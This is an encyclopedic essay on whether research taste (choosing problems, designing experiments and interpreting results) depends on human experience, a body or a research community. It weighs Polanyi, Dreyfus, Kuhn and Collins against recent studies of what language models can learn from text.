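# Whether research taste depends on human experience, values and a body

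## What research taste is and what the claim says

Research taste is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Scientists recognise it in good colleagues and find it hard to teach. It has become a practical matter in artificial intelligence (AI) research because AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and deciding what to work on makes up more of the work left for people. Some philosophers, sociologists and scientists hold that taste comes from living with a body, a community and something to lose, and that a machine without these cannot have it. Others hold that taste is a kind of prediction, which a machine can learn from the record of past research.

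### One word for several abilities

In *You and Your Research*, a talk at Bell Communications Research, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1986) treated the choice of problem as central to a scientific career. To help explain why so few scientists make significant contributions, he described asking chemists over lunch at Bell Labs what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which important problems they were working on. Later still he asked why, if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, they were doing it at Bell Labs.

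Hamming did not count time travel, teleportation or antigravity as important problems, despite their enormous potential consequences, because nobody had a reasonable way to attack them. His use of "important" therefore combines two judgements, how much an answer would matter and whether anyone could get one.

In *TasteVal*, a test of AI systems, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. The first of these is problem selection. The other two make up experimental taste, which applies once the question is fixed. It includes noticing when an improvement is no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. A person can have one kind of taste without the other. Hamming's chemists may well have run excellent experiments on questions that did not matter much, and plenty of people who are good at finding deep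 questions design experiments that could not answer them.

Kanke (2026), in *RTASTE*, adds a condition about timing by defining taste as the judgement, made before anyone knows the results, of which experiments are worth running. This excludes hindsight, which is much easier. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots), describes taste as the intuitions and good judgement that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions. "Intuitions" refers to what goes on inside the researcher, so anyone who defines taste by them has settled part of the dispute in advance. Defining taste as an ability leaves open whether a machine could have it, because an ability shows in its results.

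### Crick's choice

In 1947, Francis Crick was thirty-one, tired of military research, and undistinguished in physics. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Biographical Overview*, he looked for a new subject using what he called the "gossip test": people gossip about what they feel most passionate about, and only passion sustains the curiosity and dedication that insight requires. The test left him with two subjects, which he described in a 1993 interview, *The two areas of biology I chose to work in*, as the borderline between the living and the non-living, now molecular biology, and the action of the brain, above all consciousness. He chose the first because his training in physics prepared him better for it. In 1953, he and James Watson published the double helix structure of DNA.

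Crick based his decision on both his gossip, which showed him what he cared about, and his training, which helped him judge whether he could make progress on it. He had already ruled out much of physics on similar grounds. In *What you gossip about is what you're interested in*, he recalled that he did not think he was a good enough theorist for some parts of physics, and that experimental work in other parts was turning into teamwork and looked less interesting.

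Crick's later work on the other question, the brain, suggests that he forecast well. He turned to it after moving to the Salk Institute in California in 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *From Molecular Biology to Neurobiology, 1976-2004* quotes his admission that he had not yet produced a theory in that field that was both new and a convincing explanation of many disconnected facts. But he was about sixty when he moved, and nobody knows what he would have achieved if he had started on the brain at thirty-one, so his career alone cannot show that he chose correctly.

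### The forecasting part and the weighting part

Judging a project involves forecasting what it would probably find and weighting each possible finding by how much it matters. An example with invented numbers can separate the two exactly. Suppose a medical laboratory can fund only one of two projects. Project A would improve the test for a disease, and Project B would look for the disease's cause. A successful project earns points for practical benefit and for understanding, and a failed project earns none.

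| Project | Chance of success | Cost in years of work | Practical benefit | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a better test | 0.6 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| B: the cause | 0.2 | 4 | 4 | 40 |

Let *w* be the weight on practical benefit and 1 − *w* the weight on understanding. The laboratory ranks projects by expected benefit per year of work:

score = chance of success × [*w* × practical benefit + (1 − *w*) × understanding] ÷ cost

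With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), Project A scores 0.6 × (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1.8 and Project B scores 0.2 × (2 + 20) ÷ 4 = 1.1, so the laboratory builds the better test. If *w* falls to 0.2, Project A scores 0.6 × (2 + 1.6) ÷ 2 = 1.08 and Project B scores 0.2 × (0.8 + 32) ÷ 4 = 1.64, so the laboratory looks for the cause. The ranking flips at *w* = 1/3, even though the probabilities, costs and estimates of what success would bring stay the same.

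A new forecast can also reverse the ranking. With equal weights, Project B overtakes Project A once B's chance of success rises above about 0.33. A director who picks B may therefore value understanding more than her colleagues do, or she may just be more hopeful about B, and they can't tell which from her choice alone. Only the disagreement about B's chances has an obvious remedy. Laboratories can count how often projects like B succeed, and with enough projects they can tell whose probabilities were better, but they can't use that count to establish that *w* should be 0.2.

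Kanke's study of AI systems keeps the two parts separate in much this way. Each system read a recent paper on language processing and proposed five small experiments. It then gave a probability that each experiment would pass a threshold fixed in advance, and it also ranked the five from most to least worth pursuing. Kanke could check the probabilities against what happened. For the rankings there was no outcome to check against, so Kanke compared them with the opinions of three AI models acting as auditors. The likeliest experiments were not simply the best ones, either. Those that AI reviewers considered non-obvious, and that went beyond the original paper, passed their thresholds less often than the others but were sound, valuable and new at least as often. (All of these ratings came from AI models, and human experts might have weighed the experiments differently.)

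The two parts are harder to separate in practice than in the table. The 40 points for understanding depend partly on a forecast of what else would follow from knowing the cause. Weights can also be forecast. A system with access to thousands of funding decisions might predict very accurately how much a given agency values understanding, but that would leave open whether the system itself had judged anything to be important.

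### Three readings of the claim

"Research taste depends on human experience" can mean at least three things:

- **Origin:** human research taste in fact comes from lived experience, that is, from what people have gone through as opposed to what they have read about.
- **Necessity:** nothing without such experience can perform as well.
- **Constitution:** a judgement of importance counts as one only if a being to whom things matter makes it.

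The origin reading is about people, so biographies bear on it, and Crick's offers some support. Crick said it was not very clear how his interest arose, except that both subjects seemed to call for a religious explanation unless somebody solved them, and he was reluctant to accept one. As an atheist, he had a personal reason to work on them. But he was recalling this more than forty years later. The National Library of Medicine also names other physicists, including Max Delbrück, Leo Szilard and Maurice Wilkins, who moved into molecular biology to bring the methods of physics to a science with little theory. They had led different lives but chose the same field, so the state of the science may explain the choice just as well as Crick's biography does.

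Even overwhelming evidence for the origin reading would leave the necessity reading open. Many children learn to add by counting on their fingers, but a pocket calculator shows that fingers aren't necessary for adding. The necessity reading follows from the origin reading only if no other route leads to the same performance. A single system that had never lived through anything, but chose problems as well as good researchers do across a fair range of fields, would refute the necessity reading. Failures by existing systems support it only weakly, since they may have other causes.

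The constitution reading is about what counts as judgement, and no test score can settle it. Someone who holds it can grant that a machine's rankings lead to more discoveries than a committee's, and still deny that anything was important to the machine. Even if the constitution reading is true, a laboratory could therefore do well to work through the machine's list. The reading also has much more force against the weighting part than against the forecasting part, because a probability is accurate or inaccurate whatever produced it. The necessity reading can apply to both, since good forecasts may, for example, draw on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words.

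Agreement with human researchers is separate from all three readings. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how closely AI agents anticipate the problems and methods that a research community later takes up, and it uses "taste" descriptively, for whatever the community chose. The closeness of the match does not by itself show how good the research is, because a machine could match a community by copying its fashions, or fail to match it by preferring good questions that the community ignored. In a blinded comparison, however, experts rated AI proposals that matched no later human work as less feasible and less likely to succeed than unmatched human papers. Different preferences therefore probably do not fully explain the mismatch. The comparison is evidence about how well present systems perform, not about where human taste comes from or whether a machine's ranking is a judgement.

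### How a language model learns

Most of the machines in this dispute are language models, which developers usually train first on text and then on feedback. In the first stage, they split a huge body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. A training program then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole text. Jaffe and Sherburn give a small example with about 33.5 million parameters and 500 million tokens of web text; leading models are vastly larger. After this stage, the model can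 continue a text plausibly. In the second stage, developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Where a computer can check an answer, for example by running tests on a program, the check can supply the score instead.

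A language model trained this way has not had a researcher's experience, but people who have had it wrote much of the training text. The text also reflects how much weight people give to different benefits, since anyone who prefers one research plan to another has weighed their benefits, even without saying how. So "without such experience" is ambiguous, and the necessity reading has a strict and a loose form. The strict form requires the judge itself to have had the experience, while the loose form requires only that somebody had it and allows that written records may pass on enough of it to a machine. A language model that chose problems well would refute the strict form but not the loose one.

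### "Cannot yet" and "cannot ever"

People who deny that machines have research taste do not always say whether they mean "cannot yet" or "cannot ever". "Cannot yet" describes particular systems at a particular date and may not hold for the next system. To show that machines can never have taste, someone would have to name a missing ingredient and explain why no amount of data, training or equipment could supply or replace it. Years of poor test scores would not show this, and good scores would not refute an argument about problem selection if the tests covered only experimental taste. The missing ingredient may also be one that engineers can add. If taste requires a body that handles instruments, for example, a robot might acquire it, and the claim would apply only to machines without such a body.

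"Has not" is a weaker claim than either. Kanke cites a 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI laboratories relied on agents (language models set up to act over many steps) to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Agents may do this work badly, the laboratories may want a person to be accountable for the money, or they may not have tried using agents for it. The METR finding is consistent with all three explanations.

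## The view that taste is a bodily skill that cannot be written down

The best-known argument that research taste rests on tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Problem Solving* (1957), he counted recognizing a problem that is solvable and worth solving as a discovery in its own right. An investigator choosing a problem has to sense something hidden but within reach, compare its likely difficulty with the team's abilities, and guess whether the answer will be worth the talent, labour and money. This involves both the forecasting and the weighting parts of judging a project. Polanyi thought that researchers do this every day with fair success, even though they are estimating whether untried methods will lead to unknown results.

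### From bodily clues to a promising problem

Polanyi developed the idea in two books. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he wrote that a finding's scientific value depends on its accuracy, its importance to the wider system of theory and the intrinsic interest of its subject. What he called intellectual passions influence how scientists weigh these factors. He distinguished these passions from bodily appetites. According to the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*, appetites aim at the individual's own satisfaction, while intellectual passions lead to results that many people can share. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Jha, it explains tacit knowing mainly by its logical structure, whereas Polanyi had earlier relied on the idea of belief.

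Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, explained that structure starting with ordinary sight. When someone moves a hand in front of their face, its image keeps changing in size, shape and colour, yet they see one unchanging hand. They rely on clues from the edge of the visual field, the eye muscles and the inner ear without paying attention to them. He called awareness of the clues "subsidiary" and awareness of the hand "focal", and described tacit knowing as attending *from* the clues *to* the whole. Someone who feels their way in the dark with a stick does the same. At first they notice the stick jerking against their palm, but with practice they feel the object at the far end.

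On this account, a scientist with a hunch relies on scattered observations while focusing on a pattern they may form together. The scientist senses the pattern only vaguely at first, and can't fully say which facts prompted the hunch. Instructions don't help much, either. For example, a cyclist who starts to fall at a small angle α has to steer a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/α, where *v* is the speed. Nobody learns to ride from that formula, and most cyclists have never heard of it.

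Polanyi argued that people know their own bodies almost entirely by attending from them to other things, and he concluded that all knowledge and thought have bodily roots. But extending this argument from sight to science depends on his claim that discovery differs from perception only in range and degree. Eye muscles help people see a hand as constant, but it doesn't follow that any muscles help a mathematician choose a conjecture.

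Polanyi's case against machines is also narrower than it looks. In 1957 he argued that no strictly formalised procedure could make a discovery, because anyone could repeat its steps. By that definition, nothing a computer finds counts as a discovery. He also excluded from this argument machines that "learn" by keeping the habits that succeeded in random trials. In 1966 he wrote that people would rightly refuse to ascribe thought and feeling to a machine, however perfectly it reproduced the outward actions of a mind. This is the constitution reading, which allows that a machine might perform perfectly.

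### Dreyfus on rules and relevance

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, directed a related argument at AI itself in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs he had in mind worked with explicit facts and rules. Such a program has to determine which facts matter in a given situation. If it uses a rule for that, it needs another rule to tell it when the first one applies, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid the regress because a situation already looks a certain way to a being with a body and needs. A chair looks like something to sit on to a creature that gets tired and has knees that bend the right way. Similarly, a chemist who has spent a month purifying a compound doesn't have to go through everything in the room to work out that the cloudy flask matters. (The sociologist Harry Collins replied that sharing a community's language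 can do much of what Dreyfus asked of the body, and other philosophers put the weight on caring about the outcome.)

With his brother Stuart, Dreyfus described how people come to respond in this way. In the version they gave in *Mind over Machine* (1986), a learner passes through five stages:

| Stage | How the person decides | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Follows rules about features that anyone can identify | Changes gear at a set speed |
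| Advanced beginner | Adds cues picked up from experience | Also listens to the engine |
| Competent | Chooses a plan and feels responsible for the result | Decides to hurry, and picks a route to suit |
| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Feels that the car is too fast for a wet bend, then decides whether to brake |
| Expert | Sees what matters and responds without deliberating | Slows down before thinking about it |

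The brothers tested the top level of their scale on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. They had him add up numbers, at about one per second, while he played at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Kaplan still more than held his own. The test involved only one player, but it suggests that experts can play fast chess well without much conscious calculation. It doesn't rule out reaching the same standard through conscious calculation or a great deal of mechanical search. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions.

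Drivers and chess players also find out quickly when they are wrong. A researcher who chooses a problem may wait ten years for the result, and will probably never learn what the rejected problems would have yielded. *Intuition and Taste in the Age of AI*, a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health essay that generally favours intuition, warns that experience can train people on noise as readily as on signal. The five-stage model therefore fits experimental taste better than it fits problem selection, since a researcher may learn within a week that an experiment has failed.

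### What scientists say about their own thinking

Scientists have often described their work in bodily terms. For *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked colleagues what went on in their minds while they worked. Most of those in the United States said they used vague images and avoided words and even algebraic signs. Exceptions included George Birkhoff, who pictured the algebraic symbols. Albert Einstein replied that the elements of his thought were "of visual and some of muscular type", and that he had to search laboriously for words later.

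Evelyn Fox Keller's *A Feeling for the Organism* (1983) is a biography of Barbara McClintock, who discovered that some genetic elements move around within the chromosomes of maize. McClintock told Keller that she knew every plant in her field and watched each one grow from a seedling. She also described getting stuck in 1944 while studying the tiny chromosomes of a bread mould, *Neurospora*. She went to sit under some eucalyptus trees and came back able to make out what had confused her. As she worked, the chromosomes seemed to grow larger until she felt that she was down among them.

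These reports are good evidence of what the work felt like, but much weaker evidence of what made it succeed. Polanyi himself points out that a cyclist can be entirely wrong about how they keep their balance and still go on cycling. Einstein may likewise have been wrong about what made his thinking work. Hadamard and Keller also chose people who had succeeded, and nobody collected comparable reports of muscular images from people whose ideas failed. McClintock also had a less successful intuition. As the historian Nathaniel Comfort recounts in *The Tangled Field* (2001), she believed that her mobile elements controlled the development of organisms in general, and most geneticists never accepted this.

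Stephen Hawking's career makes it unlikely that a theorist's judgement depends on current bodily skill. By 1974, when he predicted that black holes give off radiation, motor neurone disease had left him hardly able to write out equations. But he had grown up with healthy limbs, so his career doesn't show that someone could do without a body altogether.

### Patterns that nobody wrote down

Polanyi and Dreyfus convincingly explain why the "expert systems" of the 1970s and 1980s disappointed people. Developers built these systems by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules, but the specialists could not state much of what they knew. A language model doesn't need experts to state what they know, because in training it picks up patterns that neither its developers nor the experts who wrote the text could list.

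Polanyi cited an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary as a striking confirmation of tacit knowing. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of them. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw a shock syllable, but could not identify those syllables. However, they had learned a statistical association between syllables and shocks, which quite a simple learning program could also learn. Someone can therefore agree that taste is impossible to write down and still expect a machine to learn it from examples.

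In his introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), Dreyfus accepted that neural networks, which learn from examples, escape his objection to explicit rules. But he worried about how they would generalise, since any set of examples fits many patterns and a network may settle on one that no person would choose. He gave the example of a network that the US Army had supposedly trained to spot tanks among trees. It seemed to work until someone noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken in different weather from those without, and that the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be apocryphal, but researchers have since documented many similar failures. Dreyfus concluded that to learn from its own experience what counts as an appropriate response, a network would have to share human needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that could move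 and be injured in similar ways.

That is a prediction about performance as well as a view about minds. The networks he knew in 1992 learned from small sets of labelled examples. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that records how people generalise. When writers call two things similar or dismiss a difference as trivial, they show which patterns they find natural. How far this record can replace a body depends on how much of human experience the text captures.

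### Text as a projection of experience

Yang, of Southern Methodist University, argued in 2026 that a model that processes only text loses the sensory and situational detail needed for evaluation, so its work is competent but hollow. Yang distinguishes craft, which is competence within a domain, from taste, which evaluates the work from outside that domain by considering the body, the social setting, personal identity and the values that govern trade-offs between them. In this account, text is a "low-dimensional projection" of experience, much as a shadow is a flat projection of a solid object. Yang attributes the limitation to the architecture of current systems and allows that other architectures might escape it.

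Information theory supports part of this. Let *X* be a full situation, *T* a text that depends on the situation only through what the writer took from it, and *Q* the quality that someone wants to judge. Write I(*Q*; *T*) for the mutual information between *Q* and *T*, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If *T* derives from *X* alone, then

I(*Q*; *T*) ≤ I(*Q*; *X*)

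A description can't contain more information about quality than the situation it describes, and it may contain less. Suppose two laboratories write identical notes about their cell cultures, but anyone at the microscope can see that one culture is dying. A judge who has only the notes must give both cultures the same verdict, and will be wrong about one of them.

But the two sides of the formula are equal whenever the text keeps everything relevant to *Q*, however much else it leaves out. The written record of a chess game omits the room, the players' faces and the feel of the pieces, yet it is enough to tell which side has the better position. Yang therefore has to show both that text has fewer dimensions than experience and that the missing dimensions matter to the judgement in question. They probably matter more for judging a cell culture than for judging a conjecture in number theory.

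Even if each written description is like a shadow, a language model could recover a good deal that no single description contains, because it learns from millions of them by people who saw things differently. A medical scanner similarly reconstructs a solid organ from many flat X-ray projections taken at different angles. The model still could not recover the smell of a failing culture if nobody ever wrote anything that depended on it. Human reviewers often judge research proposals from text as well. If they do better than a machine with the same pages, the advantage comes from what they bring to the reading, which a machine may or may not be able to acquire from other texts.

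Yang concedes that most professional judgement consists of applying codified frameworks, which language models do well, but argues that humans have the advantage at the frontier, where the feature that matters lies outside any framework fixed in advance. Much of problem selection happens there. The claim is hard to test unless someone specifies beforehand which judgements belong to the frontier. Otherwise, whenever a machine succeeds, defenders of the claim can say that the judgement was codified after all.

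### Concepts learned without the senses

Psychologists have measured how much language can convey about ordinary concepts. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared human ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from four 2023 models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini). Seven of the rating scales did not ask directly about the senses or movement, such as those for how good or bad a thing is, or how exciting. Six asked how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five asked how much they experience it through actions with a particular part of the body.

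The researchers then checked whether each model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. They found no evidence that the model did worse in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. All six of these sensory and motor cases involved GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely related to vision, but the two models differ in other ways too, and OpenAI has not published enough detail to separate the causes.

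Even so, the gap was not uniform. GPT-4's correlation with average human ratings was 0.93 for how good or bad a thing is, but 0.66 for experience through the hand and arm, about the same as the 0.64 for excitement. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly.) The models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues asked how much *human beings* experience each thing. The study therefore measured knowledge about human experience, which is what a machine would need for the loose form of the necessity reading to hold.

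Newer models still differ from people in some ways. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, using 21 language models, and found a large and consistent difference between the models' lists and people's. But it also found features inside Google's Gemma models that relate to the senses, internal states and social life. A model may therefore represent such things without mentioning them when it describes a concept.

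People born blind offer another test, since their knowledge of appearance can't come from sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 of them and two groups of sighted people to sort and compare common animals. When they sorted 30 animals into piles, the correlation between blind and sighted groups was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for skin texture and 0.35 for colour. This is surprising if blind people learn appearance from descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words and shape the hardest.

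Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. This inference goes wrong when an animal is unusual for its kind. For example, half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference can also be more accurate than sight. Sharks have scales too fine to see easily, and more than half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three-quarters of the sighted participants said skin.

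But blind people still have bodies and can touch, hear and move. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects, such as a fairy tale book or an instruction manual, would have. Individual sighted people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group. Blind people's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the same group, and the correlation between GPT-4 and sighted people was 0.5. Text alone had therefore given the model much, but not all, of what blind people knew. GPT-4 explained its answer about manuals by referring to "most I've seen", which is another reason to be careful with reports about where a judgement came from.

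None of these studies measures taste directly, because rating words is very different from choosing research projects. They do suggest that a text-trained model is most likely to fall short on the senses and movement, where the models generally did worse. How good or bad something is, the scale closest to the weighting part of taste, was among those the models recovered best. A text-trained model would therefore be at a greater disadvantage in judging whether a delicate procedure will work than in judging whether a cure would be worth having. The gap is not fixed even for the senses and movement, because GPT-4's ratings for touch and for the hand and arm matched individual people's ratings as closely as people's ratings matched each other.

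### Whether a robot laboratory would supply the missing body

If the problem is missing information, engineers can try to supply it. Xu and colleagues look forward to language models with sensors and robotics. Robots already do some laboratory work. In 2020 Benjamin Burger, Andrew Cooper and colleagues at the University of Liverpool described a mobile robot that navigated by laser scanning and touch. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a chemical mixture about six times as active as the starting one at using light to produce hydrogen from water. However, the chemists had chosen the problem and the ingredients.

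Arms and instruments don't guarantee experimental taste, either. In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and argued that the automated analysis had misread the X-ray measurements and that none of the materials was new. The lab had handled and measured real powders, and the weak point was the interpretation.

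A robotic laboratory could still test the argument about text. Its operators could train one copy of a model on only the written records and another on the same records plus the robot's images, force readings and temperatures. They could then compare the experiments each copy chose. If the second copy chose no better, the missing sensory detail would probably not matter much in that field. Dreyfus could reject this result, because he required a body that has needs and can be harmed, and extra sensors would not give the robot needs.

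## The view that taste is learned by taking part in a research community

Some historians and sociologists of science think that researchers learn which questions are worth asking from the people they work among. In their view, a machine is at a disadvantage because it doesn't belong to a research community, not because it has no body. A robot that worked alone would miss this training even if it had excellent sensors. A person might still get it without ever touching an instrument.

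### Kuhn on shared examples

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, gave the best-known version of this view in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He noticed that scientists in the same field often can't agree on the rules they follow, although they have all worked through the same textbook problems and laboratory exercises. In a postscript written in 1969, he called these shared examples "exemplars". Every physics student learns Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, but the formula alone does not tell them how to treat a new case. For a falling body it becomes

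*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²

and for a simple pendulum it becomes

*mg* sin *θ* = −*ml* d²*θ*/d*t*²

where *m* is the mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, *s* the distance fallen, *l* the pendulum's length and *θ* its angle. Students work through such cases until they can see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved. Kuhn thought that researchers make discoveries in the same way. Galileo, for example, came to see a ball rolling down one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum.

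The same training guides which problems researchers work on. Kuhn wrote that a community's shared examples give it a criterion for choosing problems, because members can assume that problems of a familiar kind have solutions. Curing cancer may be far more pressing, he noted, but the problem might have no solution. Hamming made a similar point about antigravity, but Kuhn attributed this judgement to training shared by the whole group.

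None of this rules out machines learning taste, because textbooks contain many of the examples and neural networks learn from examples. Kuhn denied that the shared intuitions were impossible to analyse, and mentioned in the postscript that he was experimenting with a computer program to study them in a simple form. The case against machines also depends on the claim that some of what a community teaches its members is never written down.

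### The laser that nobody built from a paper

The British sociologist Harry Collins found evidence for that claim by studying physicists who were trying to copy a new laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced this "transversely excited atmospheric pressure CO₂ laser", or TEA laser, in 1970. An electric discharge through high-pressure gas tends to collapse into an arc, so the designers used pulses too short for an arc to form. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

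In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser in the summer of 1971. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied them with information. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The successful builders had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked in one.

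The laser needed a capacitor about the size of a car battery. As Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A*, someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put this heavy object on the bench. The lead to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance (opposition to rapid changes in current) would stop the laser from working. Visitors to a successful laboratory saw the capacitor in a metal frame just above the electrode. They could copy the frame and get a short lead without knowing why the length mattered.

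Some written information was misleading because it was too exact. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, which gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. Another laboratory found such precision impossible. Yet a British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both groups' lasers worked. Knowing which details matter is a large part of experimental taste, so the study is relevant to taste even though all the laboratories had the same goal.

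However, it does not show that the missing knowledge could not be written down. Some authors had published early articles mainly to claim priority, and some researchers admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. Even the people with working lasers did not fully understand them. Physicists later worked out the effect of the lead and described it in print. By 1974 one article had supplied scale drawings and part numbers, though an American group trying to follow it telephoned the authors first.

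### What Collins thinks machines can't learn

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge, such as the correct length of the lead, is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or haven't realised that it matters. *Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from the limits of the human body and brain. Polanyi's cyclist can't use the formula for balancing because nobody can calculate that fast, but a machine can, and engineers have built robots that ride bicycles.

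Riding through traffic also takes *collective* tacit knowledge. Cyclists have to know what drivers expect of them, which varies between countries and changes over time. Collins held that this knowledge belongs to society as a whole and, according to Taber's (2013) review of the book, compared individuals to parasites that feed on it. Collins argued that only collective tacit knowledge is a problem in principle for machines, because a learner has to take part in a society to keep up with its changes.

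Research communities also have this kind of knowledge about what to ignore. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had pioneered the search for gravitational waves (ripples in spacetime), published a paper linking his earlier claimed detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalled asking researchers in the field about the paper and finding that he was the only one who had read it. They had lost so much confidence in Weber that they ignored it. Outsiders could not have guessed this from the text, which still passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server in 2015.

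Collins also sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a university physics professor who rejected the standard design of their detectors. One called it "professionally done", but they all decided not to pursue it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) lists their reasons, which included an unfamiliar journal, an author with few accomplishments, circular citations and a style typical of cranks. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking in small, closed groups, which language models can't join.

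But a program could check several of these reasons against published records. Collins and Thorne accept that a language model might arrive at similar criteria from text, but they object that a purely statistical filter would also exclude every radical new idea. The physicists knew they ran this risk too, and one mentioned the danger of missing an unknown Einstein. The survey can't establish whether they are better than a filter at spotting the rare outsider who deserves a hearing, because it recorded how they chose and not how often they were right.

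### Learning a field by talking

Collins's own career is some of the best evidence against a strict requirement to practise science. He began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years travelling to almost all their meetings. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he found he could discuss the physics with them. He called this ability "interactional expertise", in contrast to the "contributory expertise" of people who do the work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone can come to understand a practice completely through its language alone, and that this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements.

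Collins tested himself with an imitation game, a version of the Turing test in which a person tries to pass as a member of a group. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist in the field answered them. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers and tried to identify the real physicist. According to *Faking it for physicists* (2006), seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

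In 2015 he repeated the test with eight new questions and more people. One question was how ten times more laser power would change a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Another was what it would mean if two detectors ran for five years and found nothing. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4 without being told who had written it, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Average marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average marks from two social scientists outside the field |
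|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three other physicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins came much closer to the specialists than the other physicists did, even though they had far more training in physics than he had. The social scientists outside the field could hardly tell the groups apart. This suggests that immersion in a specialist community teaches people something that a general scientific education does not. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) reports a similar pattern in other groups, where people who had learned a group's language thoroughly were indistinguishable in conversation from its full members.

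Both gravitational-wave tests were small, and the main subject was also the researcher. The first test excluded mathematical questions, and Collins and Evans note that the answers had to be edited to remove obvious signs of style. Neither test included a question about what the field should study next, so they covered problem selection much less well than the interpretation of results and the design of detectors.

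Collins once argued about a research decision with Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. In 2000 Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough, and that the full detector's four-kilometre arms would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the full detector would recycle its laser light, which the prototype had not done, and whether this could introduce new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but considered it a hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins had used what he learned by talking to physicists to ask a sensible question about whether the evidence justified the next step.

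Talk alone can't pass on every skill. In *Changing Order* (1985), Collins reported that nobody built a TEA laser with help only from a "middle man" who had not built one. Someone can therefore understand a practice well enough to judge it without being able to pass on the skill, but for research taste the ability to judge matters more.

### How much body a learner needs

Collins disagrees with Dreyfus, who held that intelligence requires a humanlike body. As a counterexample to Dreyfus, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had cited Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had been severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. According to Collins and Evans, Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that she still had a body with a front and a back, and a sense of both. Collins thought it more interesting that she had learned so much with such a minimal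 body.

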